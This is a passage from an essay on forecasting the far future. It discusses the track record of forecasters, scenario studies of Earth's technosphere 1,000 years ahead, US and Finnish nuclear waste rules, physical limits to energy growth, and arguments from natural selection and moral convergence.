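The argument also concerns the content of discoveries, which a forecaster can often leave out. Someone can give a 5 per cent chance that a theorem will be proved this year without knowing the proof. But the recent record of such estimates is poor. In summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave about a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did so within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives this as one of many cases in which forecasters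 underestimated AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters were less accurate than AI experts over the previous 18 months.

But technology has sometimes been easier to predict than politics. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Nardo (2026) notes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions mostly held up and the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is only one forecast, and people remember it because so much of it came true. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from Popper's argument, at least over five years.

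A forecaster who can't foresee a discovery may still know a limit on what it can achieve. If energy is conserved, no future engine will produce more energy than it takes in. Such limits could hold for 100 million years, but they are only as reliable as the science behind them. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun could not light the Earth for many millions of years longer unless it had some unknown source of energy. That source turned out to be nuclear fusion, which overturned Thomson's estimate of the Sun's fuel but is consistent with the conservation of energy. Limits that follow from a basic law therefore deserve more trust than limits that assume people already know every way of doing something.

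Popper's defenders draw a related distinction between laws, which hold everywhere, and trends, which stop. The blog post uses it to answer Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that forecasts of the climate and advanced AI differ only in degree, since both can draw on laws and trends. According to the post, climate forecasts use laws, whereas forecasts of advanced AI only extend trends. Daniel has a point about a date such as 2100, because climate forecasts for that date depend on emissions, which depend on politics. The distinction is much sharper over hundreds of millions of years, because a few physical laws have a record long enough to support a forecast on that scale and no social trend does.

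### Small causes

Chaos limits forecasts of where a planet will be, and many people suspect that history is chaotic too. Tetlock and colleagues describe "radical skeptics" who believe that events too small to measure can change the course of history, and that nobody can then tell whether it will return to its old path or move further and further from it.

The Earth's orbit can be predicted much further ahead than its position along that orbit. Some features of societies may likewise stay predictable for longer if feedback pulls them back towards a stable state. For example, a country that starts building a nuclear bomb may provoke sanctions that make it stop. In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues looked back over 25 years for countries whose nuclear status could easily have turned out differently, and found only one, Iran. However, this was an informal judgement, and events usually look more inevitable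 afterwards.

Slow-moving economic variables are more predictable than sceptics might expect. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested simple statistical models on ten variables across many years and countries. The models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, meaning that outcomes fell within the predicted ranges about as often as they should.

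A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Some variables keep returning to a long-run average, and the best forecast of them approaches the base rate as the forecast extends further ahead. Others have no fixed average. For those, Lunsford and West found that a *random walk*, a model in which every year adds a random step to the last value, worked well. In that model, the range of likely outcomes widens with the square root of time, so at 100 Myr it would be 2,000 times as wide as at 25 years.

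It is hard to measure how chaotic history is, because it has happened only once. Alexander describes an attempt to get round this with the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, change one thing, and see how much the results differ. The game lets them compare different kinds of forecast, but it can't show how sensitive real societies are to such changes.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

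A forecast about human affairs, unlike one about planetary orbits, can change the outcome, because people can read it and act on it. For example, a warning that nuclear weapons will spread may lead governments to stop the spread, and the warning then looks mistaken.

A forecast can be accurate even if publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose the chance of a war is 60 per cent if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 percentage points of published probability reduce the true chance by 5 points. A published forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong, because it would cut the chance to 30 per cent, but a forecast of 40 per cent would be correct, because it would cut the chance to 40 per cent. At least one accurate figure always exists if the true chance varies continuously with the published one.

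A forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast. That may be possible for a government next year, but it is much harder for descendants who might not be human. Physical forecasts have the same problem when they involve something people care about. Astronomers can safely predict that the Sun will brighten, but if they also forecast that the Earth will overheat, a civilisation that believed them might shade the planet and prevent it.

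### Chains of steps

A detailed forecast is usually right only if several things happen in turn. If a scenario has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 35 per cent chance. With 50 such steps, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. A detailed story of the next 100 Myr would need far more than 50 steps, so it would almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

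Errors in the steps can also stay hidden in the final number. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years. One thinks the regime has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, but a 90 per cent chance of building a bomb if it does. The other reverses the two figures. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each would have been badly wrong about a different step. AI may have particular trouble with forecasts made of several steps, because each step is a conditional forecast. Alexander reports that in a test in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

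Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario gives the probability of that scenario, which is often much lower than the probability of the outcome. Humanity could spread beyond Earth, or die out, in many ways, and a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of all of them. Some forecasts also get easier over longer periods, because an event with even a tiny but steady chance of happening each year is almost certain to happen eventually, though its date remains unknown.

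Tetlock's forecasters answered questions about whether something would happen *by* a certain year. Forecasting how the world will be arranged *in* a certain year is a different task. It is fairly safe to predict that every border on today's map will change in the next 100 million years, but we can't infer from this where borders will be at the end of that period, or whether there will be any.

### When the words stop applying

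A forecast about borders depends on states still existing. Forecasts about companies, elections or human beings similarly depend on things that could disappear or change beyond recognition.

People can lack the concepts to describe the world even a few decades ahead. Forecasters in 1964 expected a "central data storage facility" with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that their forecast could count as true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. They had no concept of the internet, so they described something vaguely like it in the terms they had. The model trained on pre-1931 text similarly describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

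Broader terms remain applicable for longer. "Earth-originating civilisation" covers machines as well as people, and quantities such as temperature or energy use would still be meaningful if every institution vanished. But forecasts in such terms leave out much of what people want to know. Someone could correctly predict a civilisation's energy use 100 Myr from now without knowing whether anyone in it would be happy or free.

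### Falling towards chance or reaching it

In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that expert accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", which does not mean that it had reached chance by then. When Muehlhauser looked up the original scores, he found a smaller difference than expected between short-range forecasts and those of about three to five years. The nuclear specialists' results at 25 years show that some forecasts stay well above chance for much longer.

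How soon accuracy falls to chance also depends on who is forecasting. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance on questions just over a year from closing. Superforecasters did much better than chance that far ahead, and roughly as well as they did four months from closing.

"Chance" can mean a coin flip, which scores 0.25 on the Brier scale, or the base rate. A person who knew nothing and answered "no change" to every 25-year nuclear question would have scored 0.12, far better than a coin flip. Tetlock and colleagues project that the nuclear specialists would still beat a coin flip at 100 years, while forecasts of borders would do no better than a coin flip soon after 50 years. These projections don't show how long either set of forecasts would keep beating the base rate, which is the test of an informative forecast.

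In some models, accuracy falls towards chance but never reaches it. In the toy society that switches between forms A and B, knowing today's form gives some advantage in predicting its form at any future date. If the chance of switching is 1 in 1,000 each year, that advantage is about 10^(−87,000) after 100 Myr. The sceptics are wrong to treat approaching chance as the same as reaching it, but over periods this long the mistake makes no practical difference unless something stops the switching.

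### From 25 years to 100 million

A horizon of 100 Myr is 4 million times as long as the longest one in Tetlock's data. Tetlock and colleagues made their 100-year projections with the formula

Brier score = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

where t is the number of years ahead, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. Drawn through the nuclear specialists' rounded scores at 5 and 25 years, a curve of this kind reaches the coin-flip level after roughly 600 years. The straight line that the researchers fitted to the same scores reaches it after only about 120. Two reasonable summaries of the same 25 years therefore disagree about the next few centuries by a factor of five.

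Over longer periods, both formulas give absurd results. The straight line passes 1, the worst possible score, at about 500 years. At 100 Myr the curve is above 0.99, which would mean forecasters were almost always confident and almost always wrong. A forecaster who answered 50 per cent every time would do far better. The formulas describe how accuracy fell over a quarter of a century, and the data do not show which formula, if either, holds after that.

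The record justifies distrusting any detailed political forecast over hundreds of millions of years. Even on borders, a subject chosen because it changes slowly, forecasters lost most of their lead over the base rate within 25 years. Anyone who claims to know which states or laws will exist in 100 million years would need some reason to think that states and laws will stop changing.

The record of past forecasts can't rule out that some features of society will be predictable much further ahead. All the scored forecasts come from a period in which governments and technologies kept changing, so their accuracy shows only how quickly knowledge of the present becomes less useful under those conditions. If an institution or set of values stopped changing, a forecaster who knew this could predict that feature of society for as long as it stayed the same, and the failures of twentieth-century forecasts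 wouldn't indicate how long that would be.

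## Scenario studies and nuclear waste rules

Astronomers and nuclear waste regulators both describe the distant future by assuming what they can't predict and working out what follows. Astronomers who look for technology on other planets do this to get examples of what an older civilisation might look like from afar. Regulators do it because, when they license a repository, they must decide whether people will be safe from the waste hundreds of thousands of years from now.

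### Ten futures, 1,000 years ahead

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2025) describes ten possible states of Earth's technology 1,000 years from now. Its method comes from futures studies, where researchers project several possible futures, usually over years or decades, instead of predicting one. A 2026 paper by Blanco and colleagues, with the same main title, simulates the same ten states.

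The researchers began with eight choices about a future civilisation. Three cover whether resources are scarce or abundant, whether one ruler, a few people, everybody or nobody holds power, and whether society is hierarchical or egalitarian. The other five describe technology, such as how far it overlaps with the living world. Together the choices allow 5,760 combinations. The researchers compared the options in pairs and ruled out pairs that seemed inconsistent, such as a single ruler over an egalitarian society. They used the AI model Claude to draft arguments for and against each pair, but corrected its mistakes and made the decisions themselves. After merging similar cases, they had ten scenarios.

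Only three political arrangements remained: one ruler with scarcity, a few rulers with scarcity, and shared power with abundance. So none of the ten futures is a rich dictatorship or a poor democracy, although countries of both kinds have existed.

Every scenario assumes that humans have not died out or split into new species. For each one, the researchers worked out how people meet nine basic needs, from subsistence and protection to leisure and freedom. They used this to derive the amounts of farmland, city and wilderness, and from those the pollution and lights that a telescope might detect.

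| Scenario | The world in 1,000 years | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | An autocrat rations scarce resources | 30 billion |
| Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources on Earth, with cities on the Moon and Mars | 100 billion |
| Golden Age | People share power and have plenty | 10 billion |
| Living with the Land | People live by simple tools and crafts after high technology has gone | 400 million |
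| Transhumanism | People enhance their bodies and have made Mars habitable | 40 billion |
| Sword of Damocles | Crowded planets depend on fragile life-support technology | 200 billion |
| Restoration | Survivors of a collapse use simple technology to repair nature | 4 billion |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule through repeated growth and collapse | 30 billion |
| Deus Ex Machina | Sentient AI leaves Earth and builds across the solar system | 200 trillion |
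| Out of Eden | Earth returns to nature while technology's supporters live in space | 30 billion |

Only the Deus Ex Machina scenario comes close to the 1 per cent yearly growth in energy use that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed in 1964. Five of the other scenarios have stopped growing.

The researchers settle the human part of a scenario first, then use physics to work out its effects. The Golden Age scenario, for example, has 750 ppm of carbon dioxide in the air. A follow-up paper, *Strategies for Observing Technosignatures on Terrestrial Exoplanets* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis, 2025), calculates from this figure that the Earth would be about 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

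The researchers call all ten futures plausible and decline to rank them by probability. Civilisations in nine of the ten leak radio waves into space, but the researchers warn that this does not mean 90 per cent of technological societies would. They think their method could perhaps work for 10,000 years ahead if it took account of geological change. For 100,000 years, it would also have to allow for evolution. The method would not work for a million years because it starts from human needs, which may no longer apply by then.

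In the same paper, Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that nine of the ten societies could conceivably last for geological ages without much change in their technology. That is a guess based on the stories, and the later simulations give it little support.

### Simulating collapse and recovery

In April 2026 Blanco and colleagues turned each story into a set of numbers. A civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year, while its technology improves at a steady pace. It collapses if the stock runs out or if a disaster strikes, and the chance of a disaster is the same every year. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for several decades, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources. Its *duty cycle* is the share of the 1,000 years in which it has any resources left.

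They ran each scenario 200 times, varying most of the numbers slightly. Seven of the ten collapsed in every run. Big Brother and Sword of Damocles collapsed soonest, after about 200 years on average, and Big Brother collapsed almost ten times per run. The table compares six others and shows how long each one's initial resources would last at its assumed rate of use.

| Scenario | Initial resources last | Yearly chance of disaster | Runs with no collapse | Duty cycle |
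|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 240 years | 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| Restoration | 267 years | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Ouroboros | 615 years | 0 | 0% | 0.87 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 years | 0 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Transhumanism | 25,000 years | 1 in 2,000 | about 66% | 0.99 |
| Golden Age | for ever | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

The lowest duty cycle is easy to calculate by hand. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. Over 1,000 years it has six of these revivals, for a total of 384 active years and a duty cycle of 0.38.

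The initial stock raises this result. Once the stock is gone, the society is active for only 24 years in every 124, so the same rules would give a duty cycle of about 0.19 over 1 Myr. The Transhumanism scenario would also do worse over a longer period. Its resources last so long that disasters are the only danger within the 1,000 years, and the constant-hazard formula gives it a 61 per cent chance of avoiding one. Over 10,000 years, that chance falls below 1 per cent.

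Blanco and colleagues set resource use and the chance of disaster to zero in the Golden Age and Out of Eden scenarios, so neither collapses in their simulation.

The researchers changed one number at a time to find out what drives the results. The rate of resource use and the fraction of resources recovered after a collapse usually mattered most, though the chance of disaster mattered most in Sword of Damocles. They suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as preventing disasters. But this ranking depends on the ranges they tried. They varied resource use 25-fold but never raised the chance of disaster above 1 in 200 per year.

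The rules also leave out most effects of technology. A society's level of technology affects neither its resources nor its speed of recovery, so the fraction of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results. The researchers acknowledge that fusion power or asteroid mining could enlarge the stock of resources. The simulations also can't estimate the risk of extinction, because every collapsed society eventually restarts.

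A simulation of assumed rules can still reveal consequences that its makers had not noticed. The 2025 paper describes Living with the Land as a steady state that could last far beyond 1,000 years, but when simulated with the numbers assigned to it, that society spends more time dormant than any other in the table. Either the description or the numbers must be wrong. The simulations also show sharp thresholds, where a slightly better recovery moves a society from mostly dormant to mostly active. They can't show how likely any of these societies is.

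### Why waste rules look a million years ahead

Spent nuclear fuel contains substances that decay at very different rates. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, plutonium-239 about 24,000 years and iodine-129 17 million years. The National Academy of Sciences' 1995 report on Yucca Mountain states in its *Executive Summary* and introduction that most of the radioactive material should decay while a repository's barriers still hold, but some of the long-lived substances will eventually escape. At Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site that Congress singled out for study in 1987, calculations suggested that the greatest risk to people might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial.

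The general US standard covered only the first 10,000 years, after which about 75 per cent of the original plutonium-239 would remain. Congress asked the Academy for advice on a separate standard for Yucca Mountain, and its committee found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. It recommended assessing the repository at the time of greatest risk, provided that this fell within the million years or so for which the site's geology should stay stable. The committee based this limit on geological stability rather than radioactive decay, and about 96 per cent of the original iodine-129 would remain after a million years.

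*Assessing Compliance*, a chapter of the same report, explains why the committee trusted geological forecasts over such a long time. Scientists could estimate, within limits, how water would move through the site and carry waste away. Much of their uncertainty came from not knowing the rock between the places they had sampled, which is no more of a problem for forecasts of the distant future than for descriptions of the site today. Some forecasts even become easier over longer periods. For example, when the waste canisters fail matters a great deal over the first 10,000 years but may matter less by 100,000. For volcanoes, as for asteroids, the committee relied on average rates. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 million of an eruption hitting the repository adds up to 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, and about 1 in 100 over 1 Myr.

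The committee found no comparable basis for predicting human behaviour. Within the previous century, Americans had learned to pump water from as deep as it lies under Yucca Mountain, and most had stopped farming. Nobody could estimate the chance that people would live near the site in 100,000 years, drink its water or test it for radioactivity. The committee also saw no way to predict whether someone would drill into the waste, or how long warning markers and written records would last.

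Limiting how much radioactivity escapes, instead of the dose that people receive, would not avoid the problem. The general US standard included such limits, but the committee pointed out that they were apparently based on assumed doses to large populations.

The committee wanted the regulator to choose an assumption about future people in public, because any choice was "likely to be arbitrary" and a licence applicant might pick whichever one favoured its application. The committee also advised against using a large number of scenarios, because that might imply that the list covered every reasonable possibility. Haqq-Misra and colleagues had good reason to use many scenarios, because they wanted astronomers to imagine a wider range of possibilities.

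### The assumed neighbour of Yucca Mountain

In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency issued its *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, which set dose limits for only the first 10,000 years. In July 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that this 10,000-year cutoff conflicted with the Academy's advice. The court did not find that the standard failed to protect people, according to *Yucca Mountain Standards Cover Longer Term Exposure* (Environmental Protection, 2008).

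The EPA kept its limit of 0.15 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) per year for the first 10,000 years and added a second limit from then until one million years. The 2005 proposal set this second limit at 3.5 millisieverts per year, and the final rule of 2008 lowered it to 1. A person living just after the 10,000-year mark can therefore legally receive nearly seven times as much as one living just before it, though nothing in the geology requires that jump. One millisievert per year is the usual international limit for all artificial sources combined, apart from medicine, and the National Academy of Sciences reported that countries typically allot only 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts of that to waste disposal.

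The current text in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires the Department of Energy, which would run the repository, to allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate. But the department must assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology will remain as they are at the time of its licence application.

The rule also specifies an imaginary person to protect, who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, has the average diet and habits of today's residents of the nearby town of Amargosa Valley, and drinks two litres of well water a day. In a separate test, someone looking for water uses present-day methods to drill a single borehole through a decayed waste package and doesn't seal the hole carefully.

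Some of these assumptions are cautious, because people might live elsewhere or clean their water. Others are not, because people might drill many holes or dig up the waste on purpose. The calculated dose is therefore neither a forecast nor an upper limit.

The rule also sets part of the physical forecast by assumption. It defines the period of geological stability as ending at 1 million years. It also lets the department ignore events with a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million, although such an event could have almost a 1 per cent chance of happening in that time.

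### Finland's repository

Finland is close to burying spent fuel. The company Posiva plans to seal it in iron and copper canisters and pack them in bentonite clay, 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock at Onkalo, on the west coast. On 4 August 2026 the Finnish regulator, STUK, found that the project met all safety requirements, according to Enerdata's *Finnish nuclear regulator approves spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The government makes the final decision, and the responsible ministry expected to be able to send it a proposal in the autumn. Posiva drilled the first hole for a canister in late August, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026), and hoped to be ready to start disposal by the end of the year.

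A repository's *safety case* is the documented argument that it will keep people safe. Like the US analysis, the Finnish one depends on physical barriers that must keep working without maintenance. Posiva is drilling into rock that is 1.9 billion years old. It has asked for a licence only until 2070, and STUK wants the first periodic safety evaluation within ten years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. Regular reviews let engineers correct mistakes while the site is operating, but they can't test how the barriers will perform long after everyone has left.

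### When an assumption looks like a finding

Scenario builders and waste regulators both use physics where they can and make assumptions about people and societies. Readers may mistake these assumptions for findings, especially when a calculation turns them into a precise number. Blanco and colleagues conclude that a civilisation's fate appears to be "less a matter of luck than of design", but they chose in advance how each design would perform and how much luck to include. They assumed that a society with one ruler recovers from a collapse in 40 to 60 years, and one with a few rulers in 50 to 100, and they state that these values do not come from observation. They also gave five of their ten societies no chance of a random disaster.

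Waste regulators can better defend their assumptions because they use them as a fixed test, much as a crash-test dummy is useful without predicting who will be in the car. If one canister design exposes the imaginary Amargosa Valley resident to less radiation than another, it will probably also be safer for other people who drink the water. The National Academies' committee similarly said that some ways of disposing of waste clearly turn out worse than others, even with large uncertainties, but it warned against reading the results as accurate predictions.

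Simulations of collapse could serve as the same kind of test if their main conclusions held under many different rules, not just different numbers. Using a duty cycle of 0.38 as a forecast would be much harder, because it would require evidence that a society of that kind uses 2.5 units of resources a year, and the model doesn't define a unit.

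## Growth limits, natural selection and moral convergence

Some arguments about the far future are meant to work without the assumptions about human behaviour that scenario builders and waste regulators have to make. Physical limits may stop growth regardless of what anyone wants, competition may favour whatever spreads fastest, and careful thought may lead very different societies to the same values. None of these arguments depends on foreseeing a particular discovery, so they largely avoid Popper's objection to predicting history.

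### How long growth can last

An economy that grows by 1 per cent a year is about 10^43 times as large after 10,000 years. Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. If the economy were still confined to Earth, each speck of matter about 200 atoms wide would have to produce as much as the entire world does today.

Energy would run short sooner. Kardashev ranked civilisations by whether they could use all the energy available to a planet, a star or a galaxy, and a later version of the scale adds the observable universe. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth*, list the yearly energy use at each level. People now use about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, and growth of 1 per cent a year would take them up the scale quickly:

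| Energy available to | Joules per year | Years until energy use reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A planet | 3 × 10^23 | 620 |
| A star | 3 × 10^33 | 2,900 |
| A galaxy | 3 × 10^43 | 5,300 |
| The observable universe | 3 × 10^53 | 7,600 |

These levels are round numbers. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 17 times the figure for a planet, but energy use growing at 1 per cent a year would make up that difference in under 300 years.

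The speed of light rules out the last two rows anyway. Our galaxy is tens of thousands of light-years across, so nobody could reach most of its stars within 5,300 years. If a civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed, the volume it can reach grows with the cube of time. After t years, that volume is growing by a fraction of 3/t per year, which is 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years and 0.0003 per cent after 1 Myr.

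An economy can also grow by getting more value from each joule. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis suggest that AI might raise efficiency enough for technology to keep advancing without using ever more energy. No law of physics caps how much people can value a song, so the limit on energy is firmer than the limit on economic value. Still, an economy that grew by 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years on a constant supply of energy would have to end up getting 10^43 times as much value from each joule as it did at the start.

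### Waste heat

On a planet, heat becomes a problem before energy runs out. Engines and power stations turn only part of their fuel's energy into useful work and release the rest as heat, and most of the useful work ends up as heat too. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how much this would warm the Earth. A planet's temperature settles where it radiates heat as fast as it receives it, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. The warming is therefore

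ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the starting temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs (about 238 watts per square metre) and Q is the waste heat. Today Q is only 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7, so waste heat hardly matters yet.

Balbi and Lingam consider two danger levels. Warming of about 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse, and about 42 °C would start a moist greenhouse, in which the planet loses its water. Their formula gives these times from now:

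| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until 6 °C of warming | Years until 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 310 | 420 |
| 1% | 630 | 840 |
| 0.1% | 6,200 | 8,400 |

Slower growth delays the problem but does not raise the ceiling. Better engineering that cut waste heat tenfold would delay the problem by only another 230 years at 1 per cent growth. The formula is crude and leaves out feedbacks that would probably increase the warming. For heavily industrialised regions in 2100, it gives 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, while detailed climate simulations give between 0.44 and 0.54 °C.

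Solar power adds less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes from dark panels absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. But the supply is limited, and by the same formula a planet covered in perfectly black panels would still warm by about 27 °C. A civilisation could also block sunlight to offset its waste heat. Even if it blocked all sunlight, 1 per cent annual growth in energy use would heat the Earth beyond today's temperature in less than 900 years.

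Balbi and Lingam see three main ways for this to end: the civilisation destroys itself, stops increasing its energy use, or moves its industry into space, where it can shed heat over a much larger area.

### Using a whole star

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis argue that a civilisation in space could never capture quite all of its star's light. By the second law of thermodynamics, every process that does work wastes some of the energy that could have done work, so the useful output of a society living on starlight must be smaller than the star's output. They therefore treat Kardashev's levels as upper limits instead of stages that a civilisation should expect to reach.

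This result is narrow, since it would allow a civilisation to use half of a star's light, or even 99 per cent. The ten 1,000-year scenarios are better evidence that star-scale energy use isn't inevitable, although they reflect their authors' assumptions. Even Deus Ex Machina, the scenario with by far the highest energy use, reaches only about one 300-millionth of a star's output.

The paper also describes a way past the limit, which is to convert matter directly into energy. This would give a civilisation far more energy than sunlight, because the Sun will turn only a small fraction of its mass into light. Vidal has suggested that some double stars, in which a dense star pulls matter from its companion, might be living or technological systems that "eat" stars. Nobody has shown that any of them is more than an ordinary pair of stars. Even if people could turn the Sun's entire mass into usable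 energy, they would use it up in about 5,700 years if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year from today's level.

Growth in energy use at present rates must end within a small part of the next 1 Myr. Even if a civilisation came to use as much energy as all the stars in the observable universe combined give off, its average growth over 100 Myr would be less than 0.0001 per cent a year. This is a strong forecast, but it doesn't cover what will replace growth. Energy use could level off, fall, or rise and collapse repeatedly within the same physical limits. The slowdown may have already started. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed growth of 7 per cent a year, based on the data of the time, and the rate has since dropped to around 2 per cent.

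### Charles Galton Darwin's million-year forecast

In *The Next Million Years* (1952), the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, tried to predict what people would do when they reached the limits to growth. Time's *Science: Million-Year Prophecy* explains his method by comparing people to molecules in a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but billions of them together exert a steady pressure. Darwin thought that large numbers of people would be equally predictable over long periods. He chose a million years because he thought a new species takes roughly that long to evolve, according to The Spectator's *A Depressing World* (1952), and he expected human nature to stay much the same until then.

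Darwin gave the most weight to a trait Thomas Malthus had described in 1798, the tendency of a population to grow until it runs short of food. He reckoned that well-fed people double their numbers every century, which multiplies them by about 1,000 in 1,000 years and by a million in 2,000. He thought food production could not keep up, so he saw the prosperity of recent centuries as a brief golden age that would end in hunger.

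Darwin did not expect birth control to prevent this, because people who limited their families would eventually be outnumbered by those who didn't. Time reports that he thought only a strong world government could stop them. He expected no such government to last more than a few centuries. He presented part of this as a contest between races, and believed that the most useful members of society had the fewest children. Such views were common in the eugenics movement of the time, but the argument about birth rates does not depend on them.

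So far, events have contradicted Darwin. The world's population has more than tripled since 1952, to over 8 billion, whereas doubling every century would have produced only about 4.4 billion. Yet people are better fed on average than they were then. Birth rates have fallen across most of the world without either famine or a world government. In India, which Time magazine mentioned as a country with rapid population growth, women now have about two children each. In 1956 Darwin forecast that the world of 2000 would hold 4 billion people, hungrier than people were at the time. He also doubted that a contraceptive pill, which did not yet exist, could make much difference within 50 years.

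Seven decades are too short to refute a million-year forecast, but they expose weaknesses in it. One is that the comparison with a gas works only if individual differences cancel out. People copy one another, so a new habit such as having small families can spread and shift the average.

Darwin's belief in a constant human nature also fits badly with his own argument. If people who want large families have more children than others, and those children share that desire, human nature changes. Darwin noticed that people have strong instincts for sex and for looking after children, but that many feel little desire for children before they have them. This matters now that contraception lets people have sex without having children, and natural selection might eventually strengthen the desire for children.

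### The modern argument from selection

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues that human desires evolved under older conditions and have not caught up with modern ones. People who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks whenever they could, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom argues that Malthus seems to have been wrong only because of this lag and because humans reproduce slowly.

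Both brakes could fail. Bostrom imagines *uploads*, human minds running as software, which could copy themselves almost instantly. Starting from one upload, a population that doubled every ten days would exceed 8 billion within a year. No economy could grow that fast, so average incomes would fall until they barely covered the cost of staying alive. The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar argument about an economy of uploads.

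More generally, under unrestrained competition the traits that spread best come to dominate, whether or not anyone wants them to. Even a small advantage is enough, given time. Suppose one in a million members of a population has an inherited trait that makes its carriers' numbers grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. The ratio of carriers to others then grows as e^(0.001t), and carriers make up half the population after about 14,000 years. If the advantage is 100 times smaller, this takes about 1.4 Myr, which is still short compared with 100 Myr.

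Bostrom describes two unpleasant outcomes this might lead to. Uploads might outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because those that did worked more efficiently, until no conscious beings were left. Or the workers might stay conscious but spend all their time on drudgery. Music and play might survive as displays of ability, like a peacock's tail, although an independent audit could prove the same ability with less effort. Bostrom sees no strong reason either to expect these outcomes or to dismiss them.

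### How selection could fail

Selection has this effect only under four conditions, each of which could fail: the members of a population differ, their offspring resemble them, some types multiply faster than others, and nobody coordinates to stop the fastest.

Software is much easier to copy exactly than a living body, and an advanced civilisation could make accidental mutations extremely rare by checking each copy against the original. But Bostrom points out that new traits could also arise when minds learn or combine their parts. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves as often as they could, so the variation already exists. Getting rid of it might require a completely static society.

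A group with a much higher birth rate than its neighbours may still not grow if too few of its children stay in it. Imagine a religious community in which each couple has four children, while couples elsewhere have two. If half of the community's children leave as adults, only two per couple remain, which is just enough to replace their parents.

Laws partly determine which types multiply fastest. A government could tax the efficient but joyless way of life and subsidise the other so that it spreads. Secure property rights might also protect slow breeders, because copying oneself would not bring in more land or energy. Bostrom doubts that property rights alone would be enough. Powerful newcomers might ignore them, and nobody yet owns the resources of space.

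A single country that restrained competition at home would fall behind rivals that did not, so selection would resume between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a dominant institution covering the whole civilisation could control its evolution. Darwin considered the same remedy and rejected it because he thought no such institution would last. The selection argument therefore depends heavily on whether an institution could suppress competition for long enough.

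Even where the conditions for natural selection hold, the forecast remains rather general. Someone who understood natural selection 66 million years ago could have predicted that the surviving mammals would adapt to whatever opportunities they found, but could hardly have foreseen whales and bats. Different environments reward different traits, and an advantage can disappear when conditions change. Selection also need not eliminate the losers. People who value leisure, for example, might survive indefinitely while controlling a shrinking share of all resources.

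### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

The moral convergence argument relies on reasoning where the selection argument relies on competition. It holds that societies with very different histories would come to similar values if they reasoned long and well enough, and would then act on them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine a demanding version, in which most people with power come to understand what is truly good and want to bring it about. If this were right, even a world dictator might end up creating an excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

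The idea appeals most naturally to moral realists. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. If such facts exist and good reasoning can uncover them, distant societies might discover the same ones, much as they would discover the same theorems. Antirealists deny that such facts exist. They can still ask what values a person would hold after ideal reflection, but they have less reason to expect those values to be the same for everyone.

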